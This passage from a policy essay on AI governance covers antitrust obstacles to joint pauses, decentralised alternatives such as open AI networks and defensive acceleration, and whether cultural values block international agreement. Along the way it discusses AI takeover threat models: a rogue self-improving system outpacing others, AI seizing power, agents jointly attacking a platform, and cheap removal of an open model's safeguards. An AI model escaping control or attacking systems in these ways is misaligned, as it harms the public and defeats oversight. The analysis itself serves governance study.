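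The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would describe possible emergencies, and developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, look for gaps and suggest changes. Sensitive plans could stay confidential. Companies with better plans might get easier access to government contracts or public computing, and a company could forfeit a bond if it failed to act when the conditions in its plan were met.

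The registry would have exposed the disagreement over the escaped copy before the emergency. But it is only a proposal, and companies couldn't create the full version by themselves because its rewards and penalties depend on a public authority. They could start exchanging plans now. Mengesha thinks that openness might substantially improve coordination even without binding commitments. This is plausible for emergencies where everyone wants the same result, but openness is less likely to help when the right response is for one company to give up a profitable product.

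### Competition law

Agreeing to slow or pause AI development is the most valuable thing companies could do together, but it may be illegal. In June 2026 Anthropic's research institute wrote that it expected the company to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains why Anthropic's lawyers might advise against such a deal.

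The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. They treat a few kinds of agreement as illegal *per se*, meaning that no justification counts. An agreement among competitors to limit output is one of the clearest examples, and a joint pause is an agreement among competitors not to make or sell certain products.

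The legal risk depends on how the companies arrange the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, other developers pause work on similar models, and everyone resumes once the problem is fixed. If each company decides for itself, the legal danger is small because the companies have made no agreement. The danger is greatest if they sign a formal contract with one another to pause. In between, each company could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and order the pauses. That would be easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another's work. Binding promises, inspections and penalties for cheating make a pause more likely to last, but also make it easier for a plaintiff to prove an illegal agreement.

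Safety is a poor defence even under the rule of reason. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, calling the argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". A court might treat a catastrophic risk differently. But a company that loses can owe three times the damage it caused, so if a pause cost each of a million subscribers $50, the companies would owe $150 million.

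Companies already face this danger. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that plaintiffs sued the four companies in September 2026, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow AI development. The suit came days after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown.

Fear of such cases also discourages much smaller steps. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation of their models, and had not discussed how to counter it. Each company sees only the suspicious accounts on its own service, so a campaign spread across three companies may look unremarkable to each.

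But the companies disagree about how much the law prevents. Amodei asked for an exemption, while OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI was already working with Anthropic and Google on safety and needed no waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Both could be right, since sharing test methods carries much less legal risk than agreeing to withhold products.

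The lightest remedy is official guidance. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2024, and in February 2026 they asked for views on new ones. A company can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter stating whether the department intends to object. The department restarted these letters in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Better to Ask for Permission or Roll the Enforcement Dice?* (2026). ProMarket notes that the department issued some quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic for companies working together to supply protective equipment and medicine. Those letters are a limited precedent for a pause, because the companies were trying to increase supply and a pause would reduce it. Private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue despite guidance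 or a letter.

A bill that Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced in July 2026 would give stronger protection. It covers six kinds of risk, including AI that people can't supervise or switch off, help with weapons of mass destruction, and theft of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran. Companies could share information about these risks and jointly delay a model, but they would have to notify the Justice Department before any delay. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and only to address a listed risk. The department could still ask a court to stop them. Just Security's article makes a detailed case for the bill, but its authors advised the sponsors.

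Joint delay could also help the government test models. Domino Theory describes a June 2026 executive order under which developers may voluntarily submit closed models for up to 30 days of government testing. A company that offered 90 days alone would lose two months to its competitors, but under the bill several could offer 90 days together.

Critics suspect the companies want protection from competition. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for new regulations and an antitrust exemption together. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most competition experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance.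 One pointed to a long history of industries using safety to justify standards that kept competitors out.

That history is a good reason to reject a general exemption. It is a weaker argument against the Schiff-Banks bill, which leaves the burden of proof on the companies. In September, Claims Journal reported that supporters had added the bill to the annual defence bill, but that no AI proposal was likely to pass before the end of the year. Felstead's cleanest solution is a law that orders every frontier developer to stop at a defined threshold, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Under such a law, however, companies would no longer lead in setting safety practice.

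### Those who distrust the companies

A government that distrusts foreign companies can use their methods without trusting their claims. If developers publish their tests, officials in China and the United States can run them on products from the other country. A government can also require local certification before a product is sold. These options are less useful to countries without the necessary expertise. Qiao and colleagues found that most of the 24 countries they assessed were weaker at technical evaluation and checking compliance than at setting up institutions.

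Dependence on a foreign supplier is a more serious problem. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models for 18 days because of concerns about their abilities. A country that relied on an American company's AI for its cyber defence could lose access to it through a US government decision that neither the country nor the company could stop. China and many governments friendlier to the US would have an obvious reason to refuse such an arrangement.

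Published frameworks let individuals who distrust all large companies compare a company's conduct with its promises. These individuals have more reason to worry about the cost of standards. A $2 million audit would take 0.02% of annual revenue for a company earning $10 billion, but 20% for one earning $10 million. A volunteer project could not afford it. Large companies could reduce this problem by publishing their tests and paying for audits of small developers. The Schiff-Banks bill would also protect small developers that cooperate on safety, but it would not give them a say in the standards that the largest companies write.

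## The case against a single central solution

Small developers would have little say in a world treaty, a deal between Washington and Beijing, or standards set by the largest companies. Many open-source developers and security researchers distrust all three plans because each would let a few people decide what everyone else may build. They doubt that a single worldwide solution is possible, and they would oppose one even if it were.

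A central authority could end up serving the companies it should restrain. Large AI companies can afford the most lobbyists, and they employ many of the experts a regulator would consult. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, quotes a supporter of open models who accuses some of these lobbyists of stressing AI's dangers so that governments will require licences that would protect their clients from open-source competition.

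An honest authority can still be wrong, and its mistakes affect everyone who has to obey it. In the late 1980s, cod fishers in Newfoundland warned that the stock was close to collapse. The Canadian government trusted its own scientific model, which was flawed, and in 1992 the stock collapsed. The economist Elinor Ostrom notes in *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) that the fishing villages had earlier managed the same cod fairly well themselves.

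Control over AI would also give its holders power over everyone else. CSET quotes the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks closed systems that shape what everyone reads and watches are a greater short-term danger than any catastrophe from the misuse of open ones. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *d/acc* (2025) that governments exempt their own armed forces from safety rules by default. He thinks armed forces are the most likely to cause an AI catastrophe.

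Whether several authorities are safer than one depends on how their mistakes combine. Suppose a world regulator has a 10% chance of approving a fatally flawed safety method, while five national regulators, with fewer experts, each have a 20% chance of doing so independently. If the world needs only one sound method, because other countries can copy it, the chance of failure with five regulators is 0.2^5, or 0.03%. If one flawed method is enough to cause a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The case for many authorities is much stronger when the task is to discover a safe method than when it is to prevent the first dangerous release.

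### The open net of AI teams

When OpenAI began in 2015, its co-founder Elon Musk said the best defence against AI misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Even researchers who worried about advanced AI disagreed about this. Krakovna (2016) wrote in *Clopen AI* that many people had good reason to fear concentrating the power to create these systems and choose their values.

Turchin and colleagues describe how openness might work as a safety measure. In their "open net of AI teams", many projects would freely exchange ideas, data and results. No team could get far ahead, because the others would soon have whatever it discovered. The others would also notice if a team stopped sharing. When German scientists stopped publishing articles about uranium in 1939, for example, their silence hinted that they were working on a bomb. Because they shared their progress, many teams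 would develop self-improving AI at about the same time, and their systems would keep one another in check.

If one system left the network to improve itself without limit, the others combined would still be more capable for some time. They could use that time to keep it from buying more hardware or taking over the internet. A team that had never joined would be at a greater disadvantage because it would lack the members' shared results.

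The network's safety depends on how long this advantage lasts. Suppose there are 20 equal teams and one system goes rogue, so the others together start with 19 times its capability. If their capability doubles every six months and the rogue's doubles every month, the rogue overtakes them in about five months. If the rogue's doubles every week, it overtakes them in about one month. Even these estimates are optimistic because they assume that capabilities add up, whereas 19 average chess players choosing moves together would still lose to a grandmaster.

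The members must also benefit from cooperating and have a peaceful way to settle disputes. A harder problem is deciding who may see the shared results. Turchin and colleagues acknowledge that some teams could take what others publish and give nothing back, and that the members' advantage shrinks as more of their work becomes public. Publishing everything makes it available to rogue teams, but if members share only with each other, someone has to decide who may join. A club that can exclude teams and police outsiders looks a lot like a central authority. Turchin and colleagues themselves suggest that the network might evolve into an "AI Nanny", a global system that stops anyone from creating dangerous AI.

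### Bostrom's objection

Turchin and colleagues cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that openness could accelerate dangerous research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) says openness would probably speed up AI, but he expects the overall effect to be modest. He thinks safety research would gain less than other research because safety researchers already share much of their work.

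He is more concerned that openness would narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose a developer has finished a powerful system and needs another six months to build and test its controls. With a year's lead, it can wait and still be first. If every team has the same algorithms, the developer's lead may be only a few weeks, and waiting would let a less careful team go first. The developer would also be under pressure to skip the controls if they made its system slower.

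This is a serious problem for the open net, which keeps teams too close together for any of them to dominate or to pause. Supporters can reply that a long lead helps only if a careful developer has it, and nobody can guarantee that. Bostrom also accepts that developers would have less reason to race if they expected to share the benefits of AI even if they lost. A developer could try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by publishing its work now and becoming secretive once AI is dangerous. But if rivals know it can do this, they have no reason to believe its promise to share.

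Bostrom also doubts that many AI systems would restrain one another for humanity's benefit. He notes that competition among modern humans did little for the other human-like species that once lived alongside them. Openness also encourages developers to build on the same code, so their systems may all have the same flaw. The break-in at Hugging Face gives this worry some support, since the agents attacked together. But they all came from OpenAI, so the incident is weak evidence of how agents from rival developers would behave.

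Sharing code would not necessarily spread power widely. If everyone has the same algorithms, the advantage goes to whoever has the most computing power, currently the United States. But if hardware is plentiful and only one final idea is missing, a small group could add that idea to everyone else's published work and overtake them. Bostrom therefore considers the effect of openness on existing powers uncertain.

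### Defensive acceleration

Buterin agrees that openness is not enough. If people spread powerful technology without asking whether it makes attack or defence easier, he expects either a constant risk of catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never gives up power. He proposes defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that protect people, especially those that work without a central authority. An AI trying to seize power might hack computers, release a disease or manipulate the public. Buterin would prepare for these attacks with more secure software, stronger protection against infection and better ways to check information.

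He illustrates the idea with an imaginary outbreak in 2042. Pocket devices detect a new virus in the air, and widespread filtering and ventilation already slow its spread. About 60% of people wear masks when their device warns them and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak soon ends.

The arithmetic is plausible. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and clean air halves that to 1.5. If the precautions prevent 60% of the remaining infections, each person infects 0.6 others and the virus dies out. Without the clean air, each would infect 1.2 others and the outbreak would keep growing.

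This approach is very attractive because nobody has to persuade or punish the other 40%. A good defence can turn a weakest-link problem into one where partial participation is enough. Defensive technology also gives companies something to sell. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin, reports that the start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a programme for companies building it. The incubator's co-founder Matt Clifford had helped lead the first international AI Safety Summit.

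But some attacks may always be far cheaper than the defence against them. Bostrom imagines a microbe that is cheap to engineer but prohibitively expensive to protect against. He expects that in a world with many independent groups, someone would eventually release it. Suppose 1,000 groups could make the microbe and each has a 0.1% chance of releasing it in any year. The chance of at least one release is then 63% a year. A defence that stops 90% of releases lowers the yearly chance of disaster to about 10%, but the chance of at least one disaster over ten years is still 63%.

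To keep people safe for longer, either the defence must keep improving or someone must reduce the number of groups able to attack. Turchin and colleagues suggest that many AIs could watch one another closely enough to prevent such attacks or contain the damage. That might work, but it would require much of the surveillance that people who distrust central power want to avoid.

Defenders have a better chance with software than with disease, because others can copy a repair at almost no cost, while each new person needs another dose of a vaccine. Open models also let defenders search their own systems for flaws without asking a company's permission.

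Attackers can use the same models, however. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's China committee, reported that a few thousand dollars was enough to remove the safeguards from a powerful open-weight model by the Chinese company Zhipu. According to an American developer the committees cite, this model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release only five months earlier. The committees also describe break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks in September and October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese open-source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

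The committees were arguing against Chinese models, and nobody knows how many attacks open models have helped to prevent, so a few break-ins don't show whether attackers or defenders gain more. But large banks can spend heavily on security, so their losses are a bad sign for hospitals and small businesses that can't.

### Many overlapping authorities

Open research and better defences do not determine who makes the rules. To address climate change, Ostrom proposed polycentric governance, in which many authorities make their own decisions and adjust to one another "within a general system of rules". Cities, companies and national governments could start cutting emissions without waiting for a worldwide agreement, and each could learn from what the others tried.

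Her evidence comes largely from people who manage a shared resource. She and her colleagues compared 178 groups of forest users in 12 countries. Forests were in better condition where the local group regularly checked for rule-breaking and punished it. This mattered more than whether the group was formally organised or how much its members depended on the forest. Local people know the area and are more willing to limit their own use when they can see their neighbours doing the same.

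A single worldwide rule may also create a loophole that can be exploited everywhere. A scheme under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change let factories earn credits for preventing the release of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. The credits became so valuable that manufacturers produced more of the gas to be paid for getting rid of it. Buyers spent more than €4.7 billion on a reduction that should have cost about €100 million. A worldwide compute limit could similarly reward developers who design training runs to stay just below it.

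In a polycentric system for AI, a security researcher, an insurer, a cloud provider and a government institute might each examine the same model. One could catch what the others missed, and a company would have to capture all four to hide a danger. Each could also object publicly if another abused its position.

The comparison with climate change holds less well for weakest-link problems, because one country's strict AI rules won't protect it from a dangerous model released elsewhere. Ostrom acknowledges a similar problem called leakage, in which a strict rule in one place drives the harmful activity to another. Moving a factory takes years, but people around the world can download a model within hours of its release.

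Experimentation is also more dangerous with AI than with climate policy. *Advantages of a Polycentric Approach to Climate Change Policy* (2015) lists the chance to experiment and learn as a main benefit of having many authorities. Ostrom says that nobody can learn without trial and error. Trial and error suits reporting systems and safety tests, but nobody could learn from an error that killed everyone. Ostrom never claimed that local efforts could replace global policy, and her definition of polycentric governance includes a general system of rules.

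### Open models in Beijing and Washington

Supporters of open models disagree about much else. Chinese companies have led the recent spread of open-weight models, and China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The House committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe the strategy as combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding", meaning that foreign users would adopt the models because they are cheap and then find them hard to replace.

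Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, asked for more American open models at a congressional hearing on 15 September 2026 because he wanted to push back against Chinese AI, according to Revell's *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China* (2026). A bill in Congress would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The House committees later made building an American alternative their first recommendation, even though they had just warned that people can easily remove an open model's safeguards.

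The Chinese commentator Hu Xijin saw Bessent's proposal as the United States copying China (*历史性反转*, 2026). He also pointed out that China could use American open models too, and that these models would weaken the business of America's closed-model companies. Both problems are real, but neither would bother an open-source developer who wants everyone to have the technology.

Bessent and Buterin both favour open models but have nearly opposite views of power. At the same hearing, Congressman Stephen Lynch suggested that if nobody could control superintelligence, it might not matter whether good or bad people built it. Bessent replied that it mattered a great deal who held the technology, as the Chinese news site Guancha reported in *美财长放话* (2026). Buterin wants technology that keeps people safe whether or not the good side is in charge.

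The governments may not keep supporting openness. The House committees found that new licences for some Chinese models require certain large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A government that publishes models to gain influence has good reason to stop once users depend on them. Independent developers could keep using the models they have already downloaded but might not get newer ones.

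### The common rules they would accept

Most people who oppose central control still want some rules. Buterin supports legal liability, under which people who cause harm with AI can be sued. He would hold users liable first, since they decide what to do with a system, and then the companies that provide or develop it, because many users couldn't pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making the owners of hijacked computers liable, which would give owners a reason to secure their machines. Liability requires no world authority and lets people choose how to prevent harm. But it won't deter someone who has nothing to lose, and Buterin admits that it doesn't apply to armed forces.

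Buterin is warier of detailed rules because they go out of date. SB-1047, a California bill that failed in 2024, would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train. He didn't think the bill threatened open source, but its threshold soon became outdated when DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

Most supporters could also accept a duty to share safety methods and known dangers. Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good" as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He thinks outside experts may be especially useful with safety, because developers can more easily fool themselves about a system's safety than about its abilities. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes further and proposes releasing models in tiers, with more openness for those whose developers have assessed the risks and demonstrated safety. Several competing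 assessors could judge that evidence under a common standard, which would fit Ostrom's approach.

If liability proved too weak, Buterin would accept requiring makers of industrial AI hardware to build in a chip that lets it run only if three international bodies sign an approval every week. At least one of those bodies would have no military ties. Withholding a signature could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two, giving people time to prepare. The approval would cover every machine or none, so no government could exempt its army. Laptops and other consumer devices would be unaffected.

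This is a central off switch that any one of the three bodies could use. Buterin accepts it because it would treat everyone equally and its holders could stop the machines but not direct them. He also considers it temporary, since he expects that within about five years an ordinary laptop will be able to do what a supercomputer can do now. Others who favour decentralisation may not accept such a switch. In a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), Buterin and Guillaume Verdon, founder of the computing company Extropic, debate whether anyone can or should steer AI progress.

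Buterin would change his mind and want to slow down if nearly superintelligent systems started doing things that risked catastrophic damage. Supporters of the open net should reconsider if experiments showed that one system could outgrow the others before they detected it. People who trust in better defences should accept limits on publication if attackers using open models caused more harm each year even though defenders had the same tools. LeCun's position depends on catastrophes from open models remaining hypothetical, so a single attack that killed many people would seriously weaken it.

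Governments that promote open models for strategic reasons may respond to different evidence. The day after his testimony, Bessent said the United States was willing to discuss the "shared risks" of AI with China, according to Curi and Caputo (2026) in *Scoop*. The two governments could keep publishing models but agree not to release any that would help terrorists attack both countries.

The clearest proof that a model is too dangerous to publish may come from an attack after its release, when nobody can take it back. This is a problem for anyone who wants to wait for evidence, and it is a strong argument for testing the most capable models before release, even for people who would never accept a world regulator.

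## Do differences in values prevent agreement?

All five approaches need the support of people who disagree about what a good society is. Differences in values, political systems and interests are separate obstacles to agreement. Values are beliefs about right and wrong, such as whether a child's life should come before an old person's. Political systems determine who makes the rules and who may challenge them. Interests are what a government, company or individual stands to gain or lose. Sceptics often treat these three obstacles as one and conclude that no safety measure could suit everyone.

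Suppose an American official and a Chinese official discuss a rule against AI that helps people engineer deadly viruses. Both think mass murder is wrong, so they share the value behind the rule. But the American may want independent courts to review the regulator's decisions, which China's political system doesn't allow. Each may also want the other country to admit inspectors first, and that conflict of interest would exist even between two democracies with the same religion.

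Negotiators can often word a rule to avoid a dispute about values, and they can let each country enforce it through its own institutions. Conflicting interests are harder to avoid through wording, and resolving them usually takes a concession or a threat.

### What people in different countries value

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories through an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the player chooses who dies. For example, the car might stay on course and kill three elderly pedestrians, or swerve and kill the man, woman and boy inside it. By varying the characters, the researchers measured nine preferences, such as saving the young over the old or law-abiding pedestrians over jaywalkers.

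Players most strongly preferred saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The young were 49 percentage points more likely to survive than the old, so players choosing between the two saved the young about three times in four.

Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, where people had a much weaker preference for saving the young. The Southern cluster contains Latin America and France, where people cared more about saving women and less about saving humans over pets.

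These clusters are a poor guide to which countries cooperate. France and Japan are both in different clusters from the United States, but both are its military allies. Japan and the United States also signed November's San Francisco Declaration. Deccan Chronicle links that pact to competition with China, a shared interest rather than a shared moral view.

The clusters also make the differences look larger than they are. The researchers grouped countries by standardised scores, which measure how far each country is from the average. Two countries can therefore be in different clusters even if most people in both would save the child. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar pattern in 70,000 responses to three dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several. People in every country accepted diverting a runaway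 trolley towards one person more readily than pushing someone in front of it, but countries differed in how readily they accepted either.

Anyone could play the Moral Machine, so its players aren't a representative sample of their countries. A game about car crashes is also only indirect evidence about AI safety. Governments don't always follow public opinion, either. In 2017 a German government commission said that self-driving cars must not choose between people by age, although the public strongly prefers to save children.

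Attitudes towards AI itself vary more. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* cites an Ipsos survey in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos's Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than China's population as a whole, so the true gap may be smaller. People can be optimistic about AI and still want rules for it. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 70% said that AI needed regulation.

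### The same words with different meanings

Organisations that write about AI ethics use much the same vocabulary. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared 84 sets of guidelines and found five principles in more than half of them: transparency (in 73), justice and fairness (68), avoiding harm (60), responsibility (60) and privacy (47). No principle appeared in all 84.

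There was much less agreement about what to do. Some guidelines called for developers to disclose their source code, while others called for them to disclose how they used data, what their systems couldn't do, or how much they had invested. Few defined responsibility, and different guidelines assigned it to developers, designers or the whole industry. Several companies wanted the public to trust AI more, but one document warned against trusting it too much.

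Some of these disputes were between types of organisation rather than cultures. Data protection offices and non-profits were the main supporters of audits, while companies mostly proposed technical fixes. Companies also wrote more about fairness and bias than about discrimination, which is illegal in many countries. A French regulator and a French company may therefore disagree more about transparency than two companies on different continents do.

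Jobin and colleagues describe a "global convergence", but 34 of the 84 documents they reviewed came from the United States or Britain. They read documents in only five European languages, and their list includes no Chinese organisation and no national guidelines from Africa or South America.

Recent Chinese and American documents overlap on specific dangers too. In September 2025 Chinese authorities published an AI safety framework that warns that AI could escape human control or help people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. Two weeks later, California adopted a law that requires large developers to explain how they manage much the same risks. But a Chinese standard lists 31 risks in the material chatbots produce, beginning with violations of "core socialist values" such as inciting people to overthrow the state. An American legislature could hardly copy that list without violating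 the constitutional protection of free speech.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeking Human Security Consensus*, tried to separate shared values from disputed ones by studying what had already gone wrong. The team, based at Nanjing University, collected 1,126 incidents involving generative AI. Four researchers labelled the problem in each, then grouped the labels into 12 categories and three layers:

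- The baseline layer contains limits meant to apply everywhere, such as not helping with suicide, child abuse, violence or cybercrime.
- The universal layer contains broadly shared expectations, such as fairness, accuracy and respect for private data.
- The contextual layer covers religion, history and politics, where the researchers accept that cultures may differ.

They then wrote 266 tests and ran the 90 text-based ones on four American models and two Chinese ones. The American models averaged 8.2 out of 10 and the Chinese ones 6.7, but the gap between the best and worst models from each country was larger, at more than two points. On the baseline layer, Alibaba's Qwen 3 scored 8.27 and xAI's Grok 4.1 scored 8.28. Two Chinese models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a model's developer seems to affect its score at least as much as its country does.

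The scale is weak evidence of a worldwide consensus. The researchers decided which values were universal without asking the public, and most of their incidents came from the United States. Their list of failures includes a Chinese educational device's description of Mao Zedong as "narrow-minded" and a statement by Google's Gemini that some experts considered policies of India's prime minister fascist. Many people would call both ordinary political comment. Even the baseline layer forbids "extremism", a word some governments apply to peaceful opponents.

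Shared wording can also favour whoever wrote it. Participants in the study *Lost in Translation* (2026) said that widely used ethics frameworks depend on particular cultures' assumptions about harm, fairness and appropriate behaviour. They also complained of unequal influence over the rules and of institutions that left little room for local changes. Better translation wouldn't solve either problem, because both concern power.

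### Who signed at the summits

Governments have tried to agree on a common text at four AI summits since 2023. The three governments whose choices varied most clearly were those of the United States, Britain and China:

| Summit | United States | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 (ministers' statement) | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
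| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on thresholds for severe risks. China took part in the Seoul meeting but did not sign the agreement, and gave little public explanation.

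The Paris statement, which 58 countries signed, was mainly about making AI inclusive and sustainable. Britain said the statement didn't do enough to define global governance or address national security. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against "excessive regulation" and against working with authoritarian regimes. The first warning was largely about American interests and the second about political systems.

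A year later, the United States and Britain both signed the New Delhi declaration. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations among the first signatories, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) gives a later total of 91. The signatories included Russia, Israel and Saudi Arabia, according to NewsX (2026).

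Differences in moral values explain these choices poorly. A nation's moral beliefs usually change over decades, but the United States signed, refused and signed again within 27 months. It had a new president by the time it refused in Paris, but his government later accepted a different text in New Delhi. Britain refused a statement that France and Germany signed, although its values are presumably closer to theirs than to China's.

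The New Delhi declaration was also easy to sign. The text from the AI Impact Summit (2026) begins with the hope that all humanity will share AI's benefits and promises respect for national sovereignty. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* (2026) describes its principles as voluntary. The Trump administration could therefore sign it and still reject global regulation. Although the long list of signatories is good evidence that governments can share a vocabulary, it gives little reason to think they would accept limits on their own AI.

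### When a rule reaches into politics

UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which its 193 members adopted in November 2021, calls on governments not to use AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia were all able to accept this wording partly because a recommendation has no penalties. The United States did not take part in the vote because it had left UNESCO in 2018. It rejoined in 2023 and is due to leave again on 31 December 2026.

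When the State Department announced this latest departure, it accused UNESCO of promoting "divisive social and cultural causes". A government had for once cited values as a reason to leave an international body. But values weren't its only reason, since it also objected to UNESCO's admission of Palestine. Its complaint was also about UNESCO's wider work rather than AI safety.

The political obstacle is much clearer for the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which is binding. The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed it when it opened in September 2024. Members must try to prevent AI from undermining democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. President Xi has publicly rejected both as a path for China, so his government could not sign the convention sincerely even if it agreed with every technical safeguard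 in it.

The convention also shows how far interests limit agreement among countries with similar political systems. Even democracies that were willing to promise respect for human rights wanted to keep their armies and intelligence agencies out of it, so it does not cover national defence and lets members exempt activities that protect their national security. Members can also choose whether to apply its obligations directly to private companies or deal with companies in some other way.

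A binding treaty doesn't have to take a position on how countries choose their governments. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members, including the United States, China, Russia and Iran. Despite their differences in religion and ideology, these governments accepted the same prohibition and agreed to let international inspectors into their chemical plants. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, so membership didn't guarantee compliance.

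Governments can also present a political preference as a cultural one. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (2020) warns that appeals to culture can become an excuse for disregarding ethical values, but also argues that a human-rights approach to AI has to take culture seriously. Comparing North and South Korea helps to check claims that a government's position is cultural. The two countries share a language and many centuries of history, so their older shared culture can't explain why South Korea hosted an AI safety summit while North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

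### Is mistrust a bigger obstacle than disagreement?

*Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2020) argues that people overestimate fundamental disagreements between East and West and underestimate misunderstandings. It draws on a 2019 workshop with scholars from Britain, China and Japan. Some participants knew of meetings about Chinese AI whose organisers had excluded Chinese people.

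One of their examples is China's social credit system, which was a collection of separate schemes, many of them aimed at fraud or local corruption. Many Western reports wrongly described it as a single score for each of China's 1.4 billion citizens. Another example is privacy, which Westerners often assume matters little in China. In November 2019 alone, Chinese police banned 100 apps for mishandling personal data. The Beijing AI Principles of that year also call for respect for "human privacy, dignity, freedom, autonomy and rights".

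Language barriers make these mistakes harder to correct. Chinese researchers usually read English, while few of their Western colleagues read Chinese. Even simple facts can be missed, and American estimates of China's public spending on AI may have been wrong by a factor of ten. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues therefore recommend translations, exchanges of researchers and joint projects. They cite the experts who gave American and Soviet officials a common understanding of nuclear arms control during the Cold War.

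They accept that some disputes are deep disagreements rather than misunderstandings, namely those about the individual's relationship to the state and about how closely companies should work with the armed forces. These exceptions are serious for AI safety. If a company also works for the army, an inspector who visits its data centre may see military secrets, and cultural exchange won't make a government comfortable with that.

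The best objection to ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues' argument is that mistrust often comes from accurate knowledge. Learning how social credit works would correct a false belief about China, but learning more about its surveillance of Uyghurs, which they also mention, would probably make many Westerners trust the Chinese government less. Chinese officials who study American export controls will find that some of their suspicions are correct, since the controls are meant to slow China down.

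Countries' positions on banning autonomous weapons are further evidence that interests can matter more than culture. ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues cite a 2018 count in which 28 countries supported a ban. The United States, Russia, Britain, Israel and France opposed one. These five have different political systems and often oppose one another, but all have advanced weapons industries. China supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons in battle but not on developing or producing them, a position that would have let it keep up with its rivals.

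ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues answer such doubts by arguing that campaigners can change what powerful organisations do. In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees protested against a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract. But in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to develop AI for weapons. The protest had a worthwhile effect for several years, but it did not permanently change the company's interests.

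The researchers' later work is a fair test of their theory. Two of them, Yi Zeng and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, went on to lead the World Internet Conference group. The group agreed on safety recommendations, as their theory would predict, but it also complained about export controls in its report. Years of contact had helped people from different countries write a common text, but couldn't settle the dispute over who gets the best chips.

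### What independent developers and hackers value

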